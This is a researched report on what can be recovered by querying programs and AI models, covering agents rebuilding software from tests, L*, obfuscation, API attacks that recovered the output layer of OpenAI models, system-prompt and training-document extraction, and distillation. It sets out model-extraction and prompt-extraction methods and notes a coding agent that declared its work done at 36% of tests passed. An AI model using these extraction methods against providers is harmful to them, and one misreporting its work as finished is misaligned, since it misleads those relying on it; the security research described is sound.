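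An error rate of 0.4% could be fine for a tool that someone runs twice a day, but a web service handling a million requests a day would make about 4,000 errors. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million tests with no failures.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the inputs that matter. ProgramBench's tests are designed to cover the source code, so they aren't a random sample of what users do. Many of them may also check the same feature in slightly different ways, which would make 770 tests weaker evidence than 770 independent ones. And an attacker can look for inputs on which the copy goes wrong, however rare they are in normal use.

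The limit of 0.4% also doesn't apply if the builder has seen the tests. Even a builder who doesn't store the right answers may fix only what the tests check. vinext's results on its own test suite are weaker evidence because Claude worked on the code until it passed those tests.

### Learning from queries

In 1987, Dana Angluin published L\*, an algorithm that learns finite-state machines from queries. Such a machine is always in one of a fixed number of states and changes state according to its inputs.

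One example is a lamp with two buttons, P and R. P switches the lamp between on and off, and R always turns it off. The learner doesn't know what the buttons do, but can reset the lamp to its starting state, press any sequence of buttons and see whether the lamp is on.

| Buttons pressed | Lamp |
|---|---|
| None | Off |
| P | On |
| R | Off |
| P, then P | Off |
| P, then R | Off |

L\* starts with the first three rows. Pressing nothing and pressing R give the same result, so it treats them for now as leading to the same state. P gives a different result, so it must lead to a second state. To find out what the buttons do in that state, L\* tries P followed by each of them. The lamp is off both times, which suggests that both buttons lead back to the first state. After five queries, L\* has a complete guess with two states and a known result for each button in each state.

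L\* then uses a different kind of query to check whether its guess is correct for every possible sequence. Angluin assumed a teacher who either confirms the guess or supplies a counterexample, a sequence for which the guess is wrong. Here, the teacher confirms it.

But a lamp that stops working for good after 100 presses of P would have given the same five answers. The learner's guess would then be wrong, and a helpful teacher could show this with a sequence of 101 presses. L\* would add this sequence and all its beginnings to the table and run more queries until it had a new guess that fit all the answers so far.

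For a machine with *n* states and *k* buttons, L\* needs at most *n* guesses. If the longest counterexample has *m* presses, it needs at most (*k* + 1) × (*n* + *m*(*n* − 1)) × *n* queries. For 100 states, 10 buttons and counterexamples of up to 20 presses, that is about 2.3 million queries, or less than 40 minutes at 1,000 queries a second. So copying such a machine exactly takes little time, provided that someone supplies the counterexamples.

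A real program doesn't come with such a teacher. Angluin suggested testing each guess on random inputs instead, and accepting it if it passes them all. This is practical, but it shows only that the guess is probably right on most inputs of the kind tried, as with the 770 tests. A few hundred random sequences of two buttons would almost certainly be too short or too varied to include 101 presses of P, unless the learner had a reason to try very long ones.

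AI agents need counterexamples too, and they don't look for them very thoroughly when they check their own work. *What it Takes for Coding Agents to Complete Large Software Tasks* (Luan, 2026) reports an experiment at Factory, a company that sells a coding agent. On 24 difficult ProgramBench tasks, Factory compared a single agent with a team of an implementer, a validator and an orchestrator, all running on the same model.

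Before anyone writes code, the validator explores the original program and prepares its own set of tests. It later runs these on both the original and the copy, and compares the results. The orchestrator passes the main problems to the implementer, who never sees the tests. Factory hid the tests because an implementer who could see them might write code that did little more than pass them.

One task was to rebuild gdal, a large tool for processing maps and satellite images. Working alone, Claude Fable 5 wrote 17,000 lines of code and stopped when it judged the job done. Its program passed 36% of the hidden tests. The team of agents wrote 115,000 lines and passed 90%. Across the 24 tasks, the median score with this model rose from 56.7% for a single agent to 89.3% for the team, though Claude Opus replaced Fable 5 on six tasks where safety filters had blocked it.

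The team had no better access to gdal than the single agent did, so the information was available to both. But the team used 14 times as much computing credit and took about 197 hours instead of 15. Luan argues that the budget wasn't the cause, because each single agent stopped by choice. As with SpecFirst, a single agent told to keep going might still have caught up. Factory also ran each task only once per setup, and with GPT-5.6 Sol the median rose much less, from 48.6% to 66.2%. Scores for a few programs fell.

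### Programs that queries can't reveal

Better exploration doesn't help much with the shop's secret voucher. Each wrong guess rules out only one code, so the builder may have to try all 1.1 trillion. At 1,000 queries a second, this would take about 35 years. A builder who owns a copy of the program could run 1,000 copies at once, each at that speed, and finish in about 13 days. If the program runs on the shop's servers, the builder would also have to pay for the queries and avoid being noticed. If the code had 128 bits instead of 40, all the computers in the world wouldn't be enough to try every possibility.

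Someone with the source code might find the voucher by reading one line. (A careful programmer would store only a scrambled form of the code, but the reader would at least learn that a voucher exists.)

The shop's program still behaves simply on almost every input, but cryptographers have designed functions, called pseudorandom functions, that look unpredictable on every input. Each one depends on a short secret key. Without the key, the builder has no practical way to distinguish the outputs from random numbers, so even a million answers don't help predict the next one. The program can be short and may run the same few lines of code for every input, so a test suite could run every line without giving the builder any useful information about new inputs. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them.

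For some programs, the source code is much more informative than queries. Boaz Barak and colleagues asked in 2001 whether programmers could remove this difference by scrambling, or obfuscating, the code. Under their strict definition, someone with the scrambled program must learn nothing that they couldn't learn from queries. Barak and colleagues proved that no method can do this for every program.

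The argument constructs two programs and then combines them into one. The first prints a secret message if it receives a secret code, and otherwise prints only zeros. The second takes another program as its input, runs it on the secret code and answers yes if the secret message comes out. Anyone who holds the first program can feed it to the second and get a yes, however thoroughly it has been scrambled, because the scrambled version still has to work. Someone with only query access would have to write their own program that prints the secret message for the secret code, and they have practically no chance of discovering either.

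This wouldn't work with a program like the lamp, because the learner can reconstruct it completely from queries. Its owner could publish the version that L\* produces without revealing anything people couldn't learn by pressing the buttons. In this sense, there is no point in hiding the source code of a function that people can learn exactly from queries.

That is only true of the behavior, however. Any programmer knows what a sorting program does and can write one, but a company might have found a much faster way to sort. Its source code would then be valuable even though the program's outputs are no secret.

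### What stays hidden in practice

Most programs fall between the simple lamp and an opaque pseudorandom function. Much of their code is easy to reach, but some runs only in unusual situations. Chen and colleagues measured how much of each original program's code ran while agents explored it. With GPT-5.5, 55% of the lines ran with a single agent and 60% when an agent wrote a specification first. The hidden tests run about 80%, so they check some code that the agents never triggered. The agents can get some of that code right from the manual or general knowledge, but they have to guess the rest.

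Ordinary programs can also have hidden triggers that nobody meant to keep secret. One reason Factory dropped candidates when choosing its 24 tasks was that a score depended on one undocumented environment variable, a setting that a program reads from the system it runs on. A builder can guess the name of such a setting, but a wrong guess usually doesn't change how the program behaves. Yang and colleagues found no test in ProgramBench that required an undocumented option, so problems like this are probably rare there.

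Security flaws are harder to notice than missing features because a program can have them and still pass all its tests. In *Vibe-Hacking Cloudflare's vinext*, Pedhapati and Jaiswal describe running an AI scanner from their security company, Hacktron, on the first version of vinext. The scanner reported 45 problems, and they confirmed 24 by hand, though some were minor and many had the same cause. Hacktron sells this kind of work, so it has an interest in finding a lot of flaws. But Vercel's security team independently found a few of the same ones, and Cloudflare fixed them.

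One of the most serious flaws appeared only when several people used a site at the same time. vinext could mix up their sessions and send one user another's private data. The tests missed this because they sent one request at a time. Next.js handled simultaneous requests correctly, but a builder who saw only its answers to single requests couldn't have known that simultaneous ones needed special care.

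Speed under heavy use is difficult to observe for similar reasons. A builder can time the original program, but only with as much work as they can give it. If the program runs on someone else's servers, the response time also depends on the hardware, the network and what other customers are doing. Faulkner found that vinext could prepare a website for release in as little as 1.7 seconds, compared with 7.4 seconds for Next.js. The test used a single sample site, and Faulkner notes that it doesn't measure how quickly a site responds to visitors.

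The reasons for a design are usually the hardest part to recover. According to Gergely, vinext had about 67,000 lines of code, while the core of Next.js had 194,000. Much of the difference may be support for old features that vinext doesn't need. But some of the extra code in a mature program was added because something went wrong, and a builder can't tell from the outside which parts those are.

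Pedhapati and Jaiswal found an example in how Next.js reuses stored responses. If a request contains login details, Next.js doesn't share the stored response with other users. They describe this as an unwritten rule that developed out of past incidents, and it appeared in neither the documentation nor the tests. vinext didn't have the rule, so it could show one customer's profile to everyone who made the same request later. Queries could have revealed the rule, but only if someone had thought to log in as two different users, request the same data and compare the responses.

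## What can be recovered about a model's weights and instructions through its API?

Researchers have recovered all the weights of small neural networks by sending them inputs and studying the outputs. In 2024, researchers also recovered the last layer of two commercial language models, for $4 and $12. Nobody has published a way to recover the rest of a large model through its API. A model's written instructions are often easier to get, because the model may repeat them.

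Here, "all the weights" means any set of weights that gives the copy the same output as the original for every input, because querying the model can't distinguish between such sets. Jagielski and colleagues showed this with rescaled neurons.

Training a new model on the original's answers, as in distillation, rarely produces an exact copy. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the copier had all the original training data and settings, yet the best copy matched the original's answers only 93.4% of the time. Training involves randomness, so two runs on the same data produce different networks. An inexact copy may be enough for someone who wants a model that performs well. To get an exact copy, researchers treat the weights as unknowns in a system of equations and solve for them.

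### Solving for the weights

This is easiest with a logistic regression, a simple model that multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability. With two features, the probability is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*)).

Suppose a lender's model uses an applicant's income, *x*₁, in units of $100,000, and number of missed payments, *x*₂, to estimate the probability *p* that the applicant will repay a loan. An outsider doesn't know the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ or the constant *b*, but can calculate *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b* from *p*, because it equals ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

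| Income | Missed payments | Probability | ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | 0.119 | −2 |
| $100,000 | 0 | 0.731 | 1 |
| $0 | 1 | 0.047 | −3 |

The first row gives *b* = −2. An income of $100,000 raises the total by 3, so *w*₁ = 3, and a missed payment lowers it by 1, so *w*₂ = −1. After three queries, the outsider can calculate the model's answer for anyone. For example, an applicant with an income of $100,000 and one missed payment gets a total of 0 and a probability of 50%.

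Copying a model with *d* features takes *d* + 1 queries of this kind, however much data its owner used to train it. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* that this was a problem for companies such as Google and Amazon, whose services returned precise probabilities. In their experiments, on models they had trained themselves, copying a logistic regression took 41 queries on average and would have cost less than 10 cents at Google's prices.

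They also copied a small neural network with 2,225 unknown parameters. The equations for its weights can't be solved directly, so they searched numerically for weights that fit the answers. With 11,125 queries, the copy agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of test inputs. Returning only the predicted category, without a probability, made copying take up to 100 times as many queries but didn't prevent it.

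*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) describes a more precise method for deeper networks whose neurons replace negative results with zero. With this rule, a plot of the output of the neuron from the first section, 3 × (2 × input + 1), stays at zero until the input reaches −0.5, then rises by 6 for each unit of input. From the position of this corner, we can work out that the number added is half the first multiplier, and from the slope, that the two multipliers have a product of 6. Only the rescaling factor stays unknown.

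A larger network has corners like this for all its neurons. The attack finds the first layer's corners, calculates that layer's weights, subtracts the layer's effect and moves on to the next. Carlini and colleagues used about 3 million queries to recover a network with 100,000 weights that reads handwritten digits. The attack took less than an hour, and the copy's output was within 0.00000003 of the original's on every possible input.

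To do it, they needed to know the network's architecture, enter any numbers they liked and receive answers with 64-bit precision. Later work relaxed some of these conditions. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) recovered networks of similar size from the predicted categories alone. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) found that existing methods failed beyond the third hidden layer. It reached deeper layers, although rounding errors still limited the complete attack.

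Language models are much harder targets because they have many billions of weights and more complicated layers. They also take tokens as input, so an outsider can't change the input by a tiny amount to see how the output changes.

### The last layer of a language model

The output layer is an exception because it is simple and nothing complicated comes after it. To choose the next token, a language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers called a hidden vector. The output layer multiplies this vector by an output matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, or logit, which the model converts into a probability.

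A model's width is the number of entries in its hidden vector, usually a few thousand. The vocabulary is much larger, with tens of thousands of tokens or more, and this difference in size makes it possible to infer the layer from the API's outputs.

In a toy model with five tokens and a width of two, three prompts produce the hidden vectors (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 5).

| Token | Row of the output matrix | Score, prompt 1 | Score, prompt 2 | Score, prompt 3 |
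|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| sat | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| ran | (2, 1) | 4 | 7 | 15 |
| the | (1, −1) | −1 | 2 | 0 |

For example, "ran" scores 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4 on the first prompt.

Suppose an outsider sees only the three columns of scores. Every number in the third column is twice the number in the first plus the number in the second. The scores for any other prompt would also be a combination of the first two columns, with different multipliers. The table therefore has rank 2 however many prompts the outsider adds, and from this the outsider can infer that the model's width is 2.

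The outsider can also use the first two columns as an output matrix. Its row for "cat" is (1, 3) instead of (1, 0), and its row for "ran" is (4, 7) instead of (2, 1). With the three hidden vectors changed to (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1), it gives the same scores. The new matrix is the real one multiplied by a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (1, 3) and (2, 1), so the outsider has recovered the layer except for a linear change of coordinates, much as the rescaled neuron left one factor unknown.

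*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) did this with real models. Computers round numbers, so the scores never fit together as neatly as in the toy example. The paper therefore used singular value decomposition, a standard technique that measures how much each additional dimension contributes to the scores. For the open model Pythia-1.4B, the contributions dropped sharply after 2,047 dimensions, one short of its true width of 2,048. For GPT-2 Small, the result was 757 instead of 768, apparently because the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

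Commercial APIs didn't return all the scores. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but its logit bias setting let customers raise or lower the score of any token. Carlini and colleagues could work out every score by raising four tokens at a time into the top five, next to a fixed token for comparison. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this takes about 25,000 queries for each prompt.

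OpenAI gave them permission to try the attack on five of its models and confirmed that all five widths were correct.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

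"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" reports recovering the output projection matrix only for OpenAI's ada and babbage models. The researchers deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI asked them not to publish the widths of two GPT-3.5 models.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness. They collected nearly 6,000 full lists of scores from gpt-3.5-turbo and saw the drop between 4,600 and 4,650 dimensions. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, since developers usually choose powers of two and a few hundred faulty answers would have inflated the result. Most known models of that width have about 7 billion weights, so they suggested that gpt-3.5-turbo used a similar number for each token.

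The output matrix is only a small part of a model. In LLaMA 7B, an open model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it contains about 131 million numbers. That is less than 2% of the model, and the share falls to about 0.4% in LLaMA 65B. Finlayson and colleagues doubt that knowing the width would help a competitor improve its own model. They argue that customers could benefit more, because the recovered layer works as a signature. If a provider quietly replaces its model, the signature changes. If the scores change but the signature doesn't, the provider may have edited a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model.

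### What current APIs still reveal

Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial providers now return a log-probability only for the token the model chose, and no longer offer logit bias. Practice evidently varies, since *What do your logits know?* (2026) assumes an attacker could get the top 20 scores from a standard API. But even with those scores, the 2024 attack wouldn't work without logit bias, because customers couldn't bring other tokens into the top 20.

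Ellis and colleagues found a slower way to estimate the width. They sent prompts made of unusual characters, such as Braille and emoji, so that the model had no obvious way to continue. Then they sampled the next token up to a million times per prompt and recorded the log-probability of each sampled token. Eventually many of the same tokens appeared for many of the prompts, which gave them a table like the one above.

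On 32 open models, the estimated width was off by 23% on average and exactly right for four. The attack needed a median of about 400 billion tokens per model, and 12 to 190 times as many as the 2024 method. At $1 per million tokens, the median attack would cost about $400,000 for a rough estimate of one number. Response times were also used to estimate the number of layers and the total number of weights, and for models with at least 3 billion weights, these estimates were off by about 50% on average. The researchers ran the models themselves, and response times from a busy commercial service would probably be harder to interpret.

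Even with the older, less restrictive APIs, learning more about the last layer quickly becomes expensive. Most language models rescale the hidden vector to a standard length before multiplying it by the output matrix. If the hidden vector has two dimensions, the rescaled vectors lie on a circle and the scores lie on an ellipse. The shape of the ellipse shows how the matrix stretches the circle, which removes much of the uncertainty about the coordinates.

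Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, recovered the ellipse of a model with a width of 64. Doing the same for a model with 70 billion weights and a width of 8,192 would require about 33.6 million lists of scores, which would cost over $16 million. Fitting the ellipse would then take thousands of years with their method on 64 processors, though they warn that this is a rough extrapolation.

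### Why nobody has recovered a whole large model

Two papers from August 2026 reached deeper into modern models, but only by giving the attacker access that an API doesn't provide. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, Shi and Fu (2026) took single feed-forward blocks out of the open models Qwen, Llama and Gemma, chose their inputs and read their outputs. Feed-forward blocks contain a large share of a model's weights.

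Each unit in these blocks computes two weighted sums of its inputs, *a* and *b*. In Qwen and Llama, it then multiplies *b* by *a*/2 + (*a*/2) tanh(*a*/2). If the attacker reverses the sign of every input, both *a* and *b* change sign. Half the sum of the two outputs is then *ab*/2, and half the difference is (*a*/2) tanh(*a*/2) × *b*. The half-difference stays the same if the signs of all the weights in *a* are reversed, so Shi and Fu used it first to work out the sizes of the weights, then used the half-sum to find the signs.

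With high-precision arithmetic, the recovered copies of six Qwen blocks had median errors below 0.001%, though Shi and Fu tested only 128 of the outputs. At the lower precision that companies normally use to run models, median errors ranged from 0.3% to 4.6% across four tests, and none of the copies matched every stored weight.

In *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, Hasan and Vassilev (2026) reconstructed feed-forward blocks from small image classifiers. They needed 8,193 queries to recover the approximate directions of a block's first-layer weights. They then fitted the block's remaining weights and replaced the original block with the copy. The classifier gave the same answer as before on more than 92% of images. Their method uses 2*d*² + 1 queries for a block of width *d*. A block of width 4,096 would require about 34 million queries, which a determined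 attacker could probably make.

The main obstacle may be access to the model's inner layers rather than the number of queries. An API customer can't choose the inputs to a block in the middle of the model, because the earlier layers compute them from the prompt. The customer can't read the block's output either, because later layers transform it first. Shi and Fu say that working out a block's output from the model's final output remains an unsolved problem. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to get past the last layer, and *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026), which studies the question mathematically, covers only simplified models. Full recovery hasn't been proven impossible, but the importance of access means that companies should be careful about letting customers run parts of a model separately. Hasan and Vassilev mention this as a way an attacker might get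 the access they assumed in their work.

### Written instructions

Users may be able to get a model to repeat its system prompt. Token scores can also reveal the prompt. Finlayson and colleagues note that other researchers have trained models to reconstruct hidden text from those scores.

The prompt a model repeats back may not be accurate, since language models can also generate plausible instructions they were never given. Getting the same long passage word for word in many separate conversations makes this less likely, but only the developer can confirm that the text is right.

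In late 2025, Richard Weiss recovered a long document from Claude Opus 4.5 that described the character and values Anthropic wanted Claude to have. The model had memorized much of the document in training, rather than reading it from the system prompt. Weiss asked for the text many times and kept the wording on which the answers agreed. Amanda Askell of Anthropic then confirmed that the text was based on a real document that the company had trained Claude on, and said that the recovered versions were mostly faithful but not always accurate.

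In January 2026, Anthropic published a newer version of the document, which it calls Claude's constitution, and allowed anyone to reuse it. Competitors therefore no longer need to extract it. They could put it in their own model's system prompt or train a model on it.

It's less clear how much such a model would behave like Claude. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) tested several kinds of training on older Claude models. Training on documents about the constitution improved the models' behavior, and so did training on stories about AIs that behave well. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehavior to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas. Training on cases like those in the test also improved the test score, but not the results of separate audits.

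Publishing the constitution probably gives away something useful, because a developer could use it to try to create similar training material. But the developer would still have to write that material and find out which kinds work. Kutasov and colleagues used Anthropic's own models, and the same training might affect another company's model differently.

The constitution is also a much looser specification than the ones Ding and colleagues wrote for rebuilding software. A document about character has to leave a lot to judgment, so two models could both follow it reasonably well and still give quite different answers. A model also can't learn to program or do mathematics from it. A competitor who wants Claude's abilities would get more from training a model on Claude's answers.

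## How much of a model's ability passes to a student trained on its answers?

A student can learn much of what its teacher does well, but only if it is already capable before training, and mostly on the kinds of tasks in its training examples. Results with coding agents are less consistent, and in one recent experiment a student became worse at fixing software after training on a stronger model's work.

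### Collecting the answers

A developer copying a model first has to choose prompts. The think tank CNAS (2026) points out that the developer can target particular skills by deciding what to ask and how often.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, chose prompts in two ways when they imitated ChatGPT. To copy a narrow skill, answering trivia questions about topics in Wikipedia, they started with ten question-and-answer pairs. They showed ChatGPT five of these at a time and asked for similar ones, which gave them 6,000 new examples. To copy ChatGPT more broadly, they gathered answers that people had already posted online, including about 50,000 conversations from the website ShareGPT, so they didn't need to query ChatGPT themselves.

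The copier can then filter out wrong answers. In mathematics, a program can compare the final result with the known answer, and in programming it can run tests. Essays and medical advice are much harder to check automatically, so more of the teacher's mistakes stay in the data.

For an agent, each training example is a trajectory, a record of the agent's commands and the computer's responses during a task. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) notes that developers can filter, rebalance and reuse trajectories after collecting them. A copier who loses access to the teacher can therefore still train new students on the trajectories already collected.

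### Training on text or on probabilities

The simplest training method uses only the teacher's text. The student reads the prompt and the teacher's answer one token at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the token that the teacher actually wrote. For an answer with *n* tokens, the loss is

−(1/*n*) × [ln *p*(*y*₁) + ln *p*(*y*₂) + … + ln *p*(*yₙ*)],

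where *p*(*yᵢ*) is the student's probability for the teacher's *i*-th token, given the prompt and all earlier tokens. If an answer has three tokens and the student gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, the loss is (0.69 + 0.22 + 2.30)/3, or about 1.07. Raising the last probability to 0.5 would cut the loss to 0.54.

In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) used more information from the teacher, including its probabilities for all possible answers. They could see these because they were shrinking their own models. They observed that even the probabilities of wrong answers are informative. An image classifier is unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but many times less likely to mistake it for a carrot.

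Such probabilities are often too small to affect training much. Hinton and colleagues therefore divided all the teacher's scores *zᵢ* by a number *T*, called the temperature, before converting them to probabilities:

*pᵢ* = e^(*zᵢ*/*T*) / (e^(*z*₁/*T*) + e^(*z*₂/*T*) + …).

With made-up scores for a photo of a BMW, the effect looks like this:

| Label | Score | Probability at *T* = 1 | Probability at *T* = 5 |
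|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 10 | 99.7% | 69.6% |
| Garbage truck | 4 | 0.25% | 21.0% |
| Carrot | 0 | 0.005% | 9.4% |

The student computes its own probabilities *qᵢ* at the same temperature, and training minimizes the loss −(*p*₁ ln *q*₁ + *p*₂ ln *q*₂ + …). When the correct labels are known, Hinton and colleagues add the ordinary loss on the correct label, with a considerably lower weight. They also multiply the first loss by *T*², because its effect on the student's parameters otherwise shrinks by that factor as the temperature rises.

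"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports an experiment on images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained in the normal way made 146. When the small network was also trained to match the probabilities the large network gave each digit, it made 74.

In another test, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student misread 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test, mostly because the number that sets its general tendency to answer "3" was too low. After they corrected that number, it recognized 98.6% of the threes without having seen one in training. They chose the correction that gave the best test results, so the figure is slightly optimistic. Still, the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits, such as an 8 that looks a bit like a 3, evidently contained a lot of information about 3s.

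An ordinary API permits the first method but only a rough version of the second. Some providers return log-probabilities for up to about 20 of the most likely tokens at each step, and others return fewer or none. But the two losses are closely related. If a teacher starts its answer with "Yes" 70% of the time and "No" 30% of the time, the text-only loss for that token, averaged over many answers, is −0.7 ln *q*(Yes) − 0.3 ln *q*(No). This equals Hinton and colleagues' loss at a temperature of 1. A copier can partly make up for the missing probabilities by collecting more answers, but tokens with a probability of one in a million will almost never appear.

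### The teacher as a grader

A teacher can also help by judging the student's answers instead of writing its own. In reinforcement learning, the student attempts each task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. A program can grade a calculation, but for work that is harder to check, a copier can ask the teacher which of two attempts is better. That choice contains at most one bit of information, far less than a full answer, but it applies to the student's own work, including mistakes the teacher would never have made.

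Models can produce the tasks as well. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, started from questions that programmers posted on Stack Overflow. A language model turned each question into a task with instructions, files, a solution and tests. Another model reviewed the tests for common defects, such as requirements that didn't follow from the task. Finally, a program ran the solution and kept the task only if the solution passed the tests.

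A competitor could use a teacher to write tasks and grade answers without training on any of the teacher's own answers. Since November 20, 2026, OpenAI's usage policies have also banned using its models to write tasks, grade answers or select data for a competing model, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

In on-policy distillation, the teacher grades every token. The student works on a task, and the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to write each of the student's tokens. In one version, the score for a token is

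ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability).

If the student gave a command a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.05, the score is about −2.3, and training makes the command less likely. The method requires the teacher's probabilities for text that another model wrote. Most commercial APIs don't supply these, so the method is mainly useful with teachers whose weights the developer owns or can download.

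### What the copier must already have

A copier normally starts with a pretrained model, which has already learned from a huge amount of text. Gudibande and colleagues compared starting models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights and imitation datasets of 0.3 to 150 million tokens. Larger starting models scored better on their tests, while more imitation data brought little improvement and sometimes lowered the scores. Copiers can now download far stronger starting models than any available in 2023.

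Copiers also need computing power. The Frontier Model Forum writes that a student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the copier obtains and how much compute is available for training. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues could combine distillation with reinforcement learning only for models of up to 3 billion weights, because they lacked the compute for larger ones. A well-funded AI company could do this with much larger models.

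Training also takes people who can tell when it is going wrong. In *SWE-OPD*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained one student with on-policy distillation. Its loss fell steadily even though it had started repeating itself badly, so a team that looked only at the loss would have thought the training was working. The loss covered only the tokens to which the student gave the highest probability, and the researchers think it may have pushed probability onto other tokens.

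How much a copier gains from using a teacher model depends on how much data and compute the copier has. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) compares distillation with ordinary training on text, using cross-entropy, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Given enough data or compute, a distilled student can't do better than an ordinary model of the same size. Distillation is more efficient only if the student's training data or compute stays below a threshold that depends on its size, and the teacher either already exists or is worth training for other purposes.

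Someone who copies a commercial model automatically meets the second condition, because another company has paid for the teacher. This makes distillation attractive to developers with limited budgets. The result also implies that a teacher is a shortcut to abilities that a developer could, in principle, reach without one. But the result assumes there is enough suitable training data. Good solutions to hard research problems are much scarcer than ordinary text, and a strong teacher may be the cheapest way to get more of them.

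### Copying style without ability

In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open models had not come close to matching ChatGPT by training on its answers, though many people believed they had. The researchers' own models looked impressive at first. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

The students had mostly learned how ChatGPT writes. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untrained model also used a list only 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the student with the most training data and 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. One student gave a confident, well-organized explanation of a machine learning method that resembled ChatGPT's answer in form but was completely wrong.

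On tests of knowledge, programming and problem solving, training on the broad collection of answers brought no improvement. The trivia scores show why the choice of examples matters:

| Model | No imitation | Broad examples | Trivia examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| 13 billion weights | 20 | 15 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Training on only about 6,000 trivia examples closed nearly two-thirds of the larger student's gap to ChatGPT on this test, while training on the much larger broad collection lowered the student's score. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that copying one narrow skill is far more feasible than copying a whole model. In their view, a model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, and a modest amount of later training mainly helps it use knowledge it already has.

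### Reasoning traces

Distillation looked much more powerful in early 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes long reasoning traces, along with smaller Qwen and Llama models trained on R1's reasoning and answers. Soon afterwards, "s1: Simple test-time scaling" trained a Qwen model on only 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from a Google Gemini model. In both cases, the students became much better at competition mathematics.

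This doesn't really contradict the 2023 results. The new students had much stronger starting models, which had already learned most of the mathematics they needed. Their training examples concentrated on a few subjects, as the trivia set had, and included the steps that led to each answer. A student that sees only "the answer is 204" has to work out the method, but a reasoning trace shows how to divide the problem into parts, check a result and give up on an approach that isn't working. These changes were made together, so we can't tell from the comparison how much each contributed.

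Researchers disagree about whether distillation or reinforcement learning helps more on its own. Javaheri and colleagues compared the two on the same mathematics questions, usually with a 14-billion-weight Qwen model as the teacher. Reinforcement learning did better in almost every case, with one exception among the Qwen models, but distillation followed by reinforcement learning did better than either alone.

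They explain this by looking at how often a model solves a problem at least once in many attempts. Distillation raised this rate more than reinforcement learning did, although it improved single-attempt accuracy less. Reinforcement learning can only reward a correct solution if the student sometimes finds one. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, 64 attempts will include a correct solution only about 6% of the time. If distillation raises the chance to 1 in 20, they will include one about 96% of the time, which gives reinforcement learning correct solutions to reward.

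The score right after distillation can therefore underestimate how well the copier's model will eventually perform. Some of that final ability comes from the copier's own training, so a student that matches its teacher didn't necessarily get all its skill from the teacher's answers.

### Full traces and summaries

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic now show customers only summaries of their models' reasoning traces. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) tested how much difference this makes. The teacher, a model in the class of GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest, worked on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI trained two students from the same starting model, one on the reasoning summaries that a customer would get and the other on the full traces. Both then received a small amount of reinforcement learning.

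The students took two cybersecurity tests. ExploitBench measures how well a model can exploit known flaws in software such as browsers. With the largest reasoning budget, about 520,000 tokens by OpenAI's weighted count, 日本時事新聞 gives these scores:

| Test | Stage | Summaries | Full traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After | 26.2% | 36.0% |
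| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | 30.6% | 38.4% |
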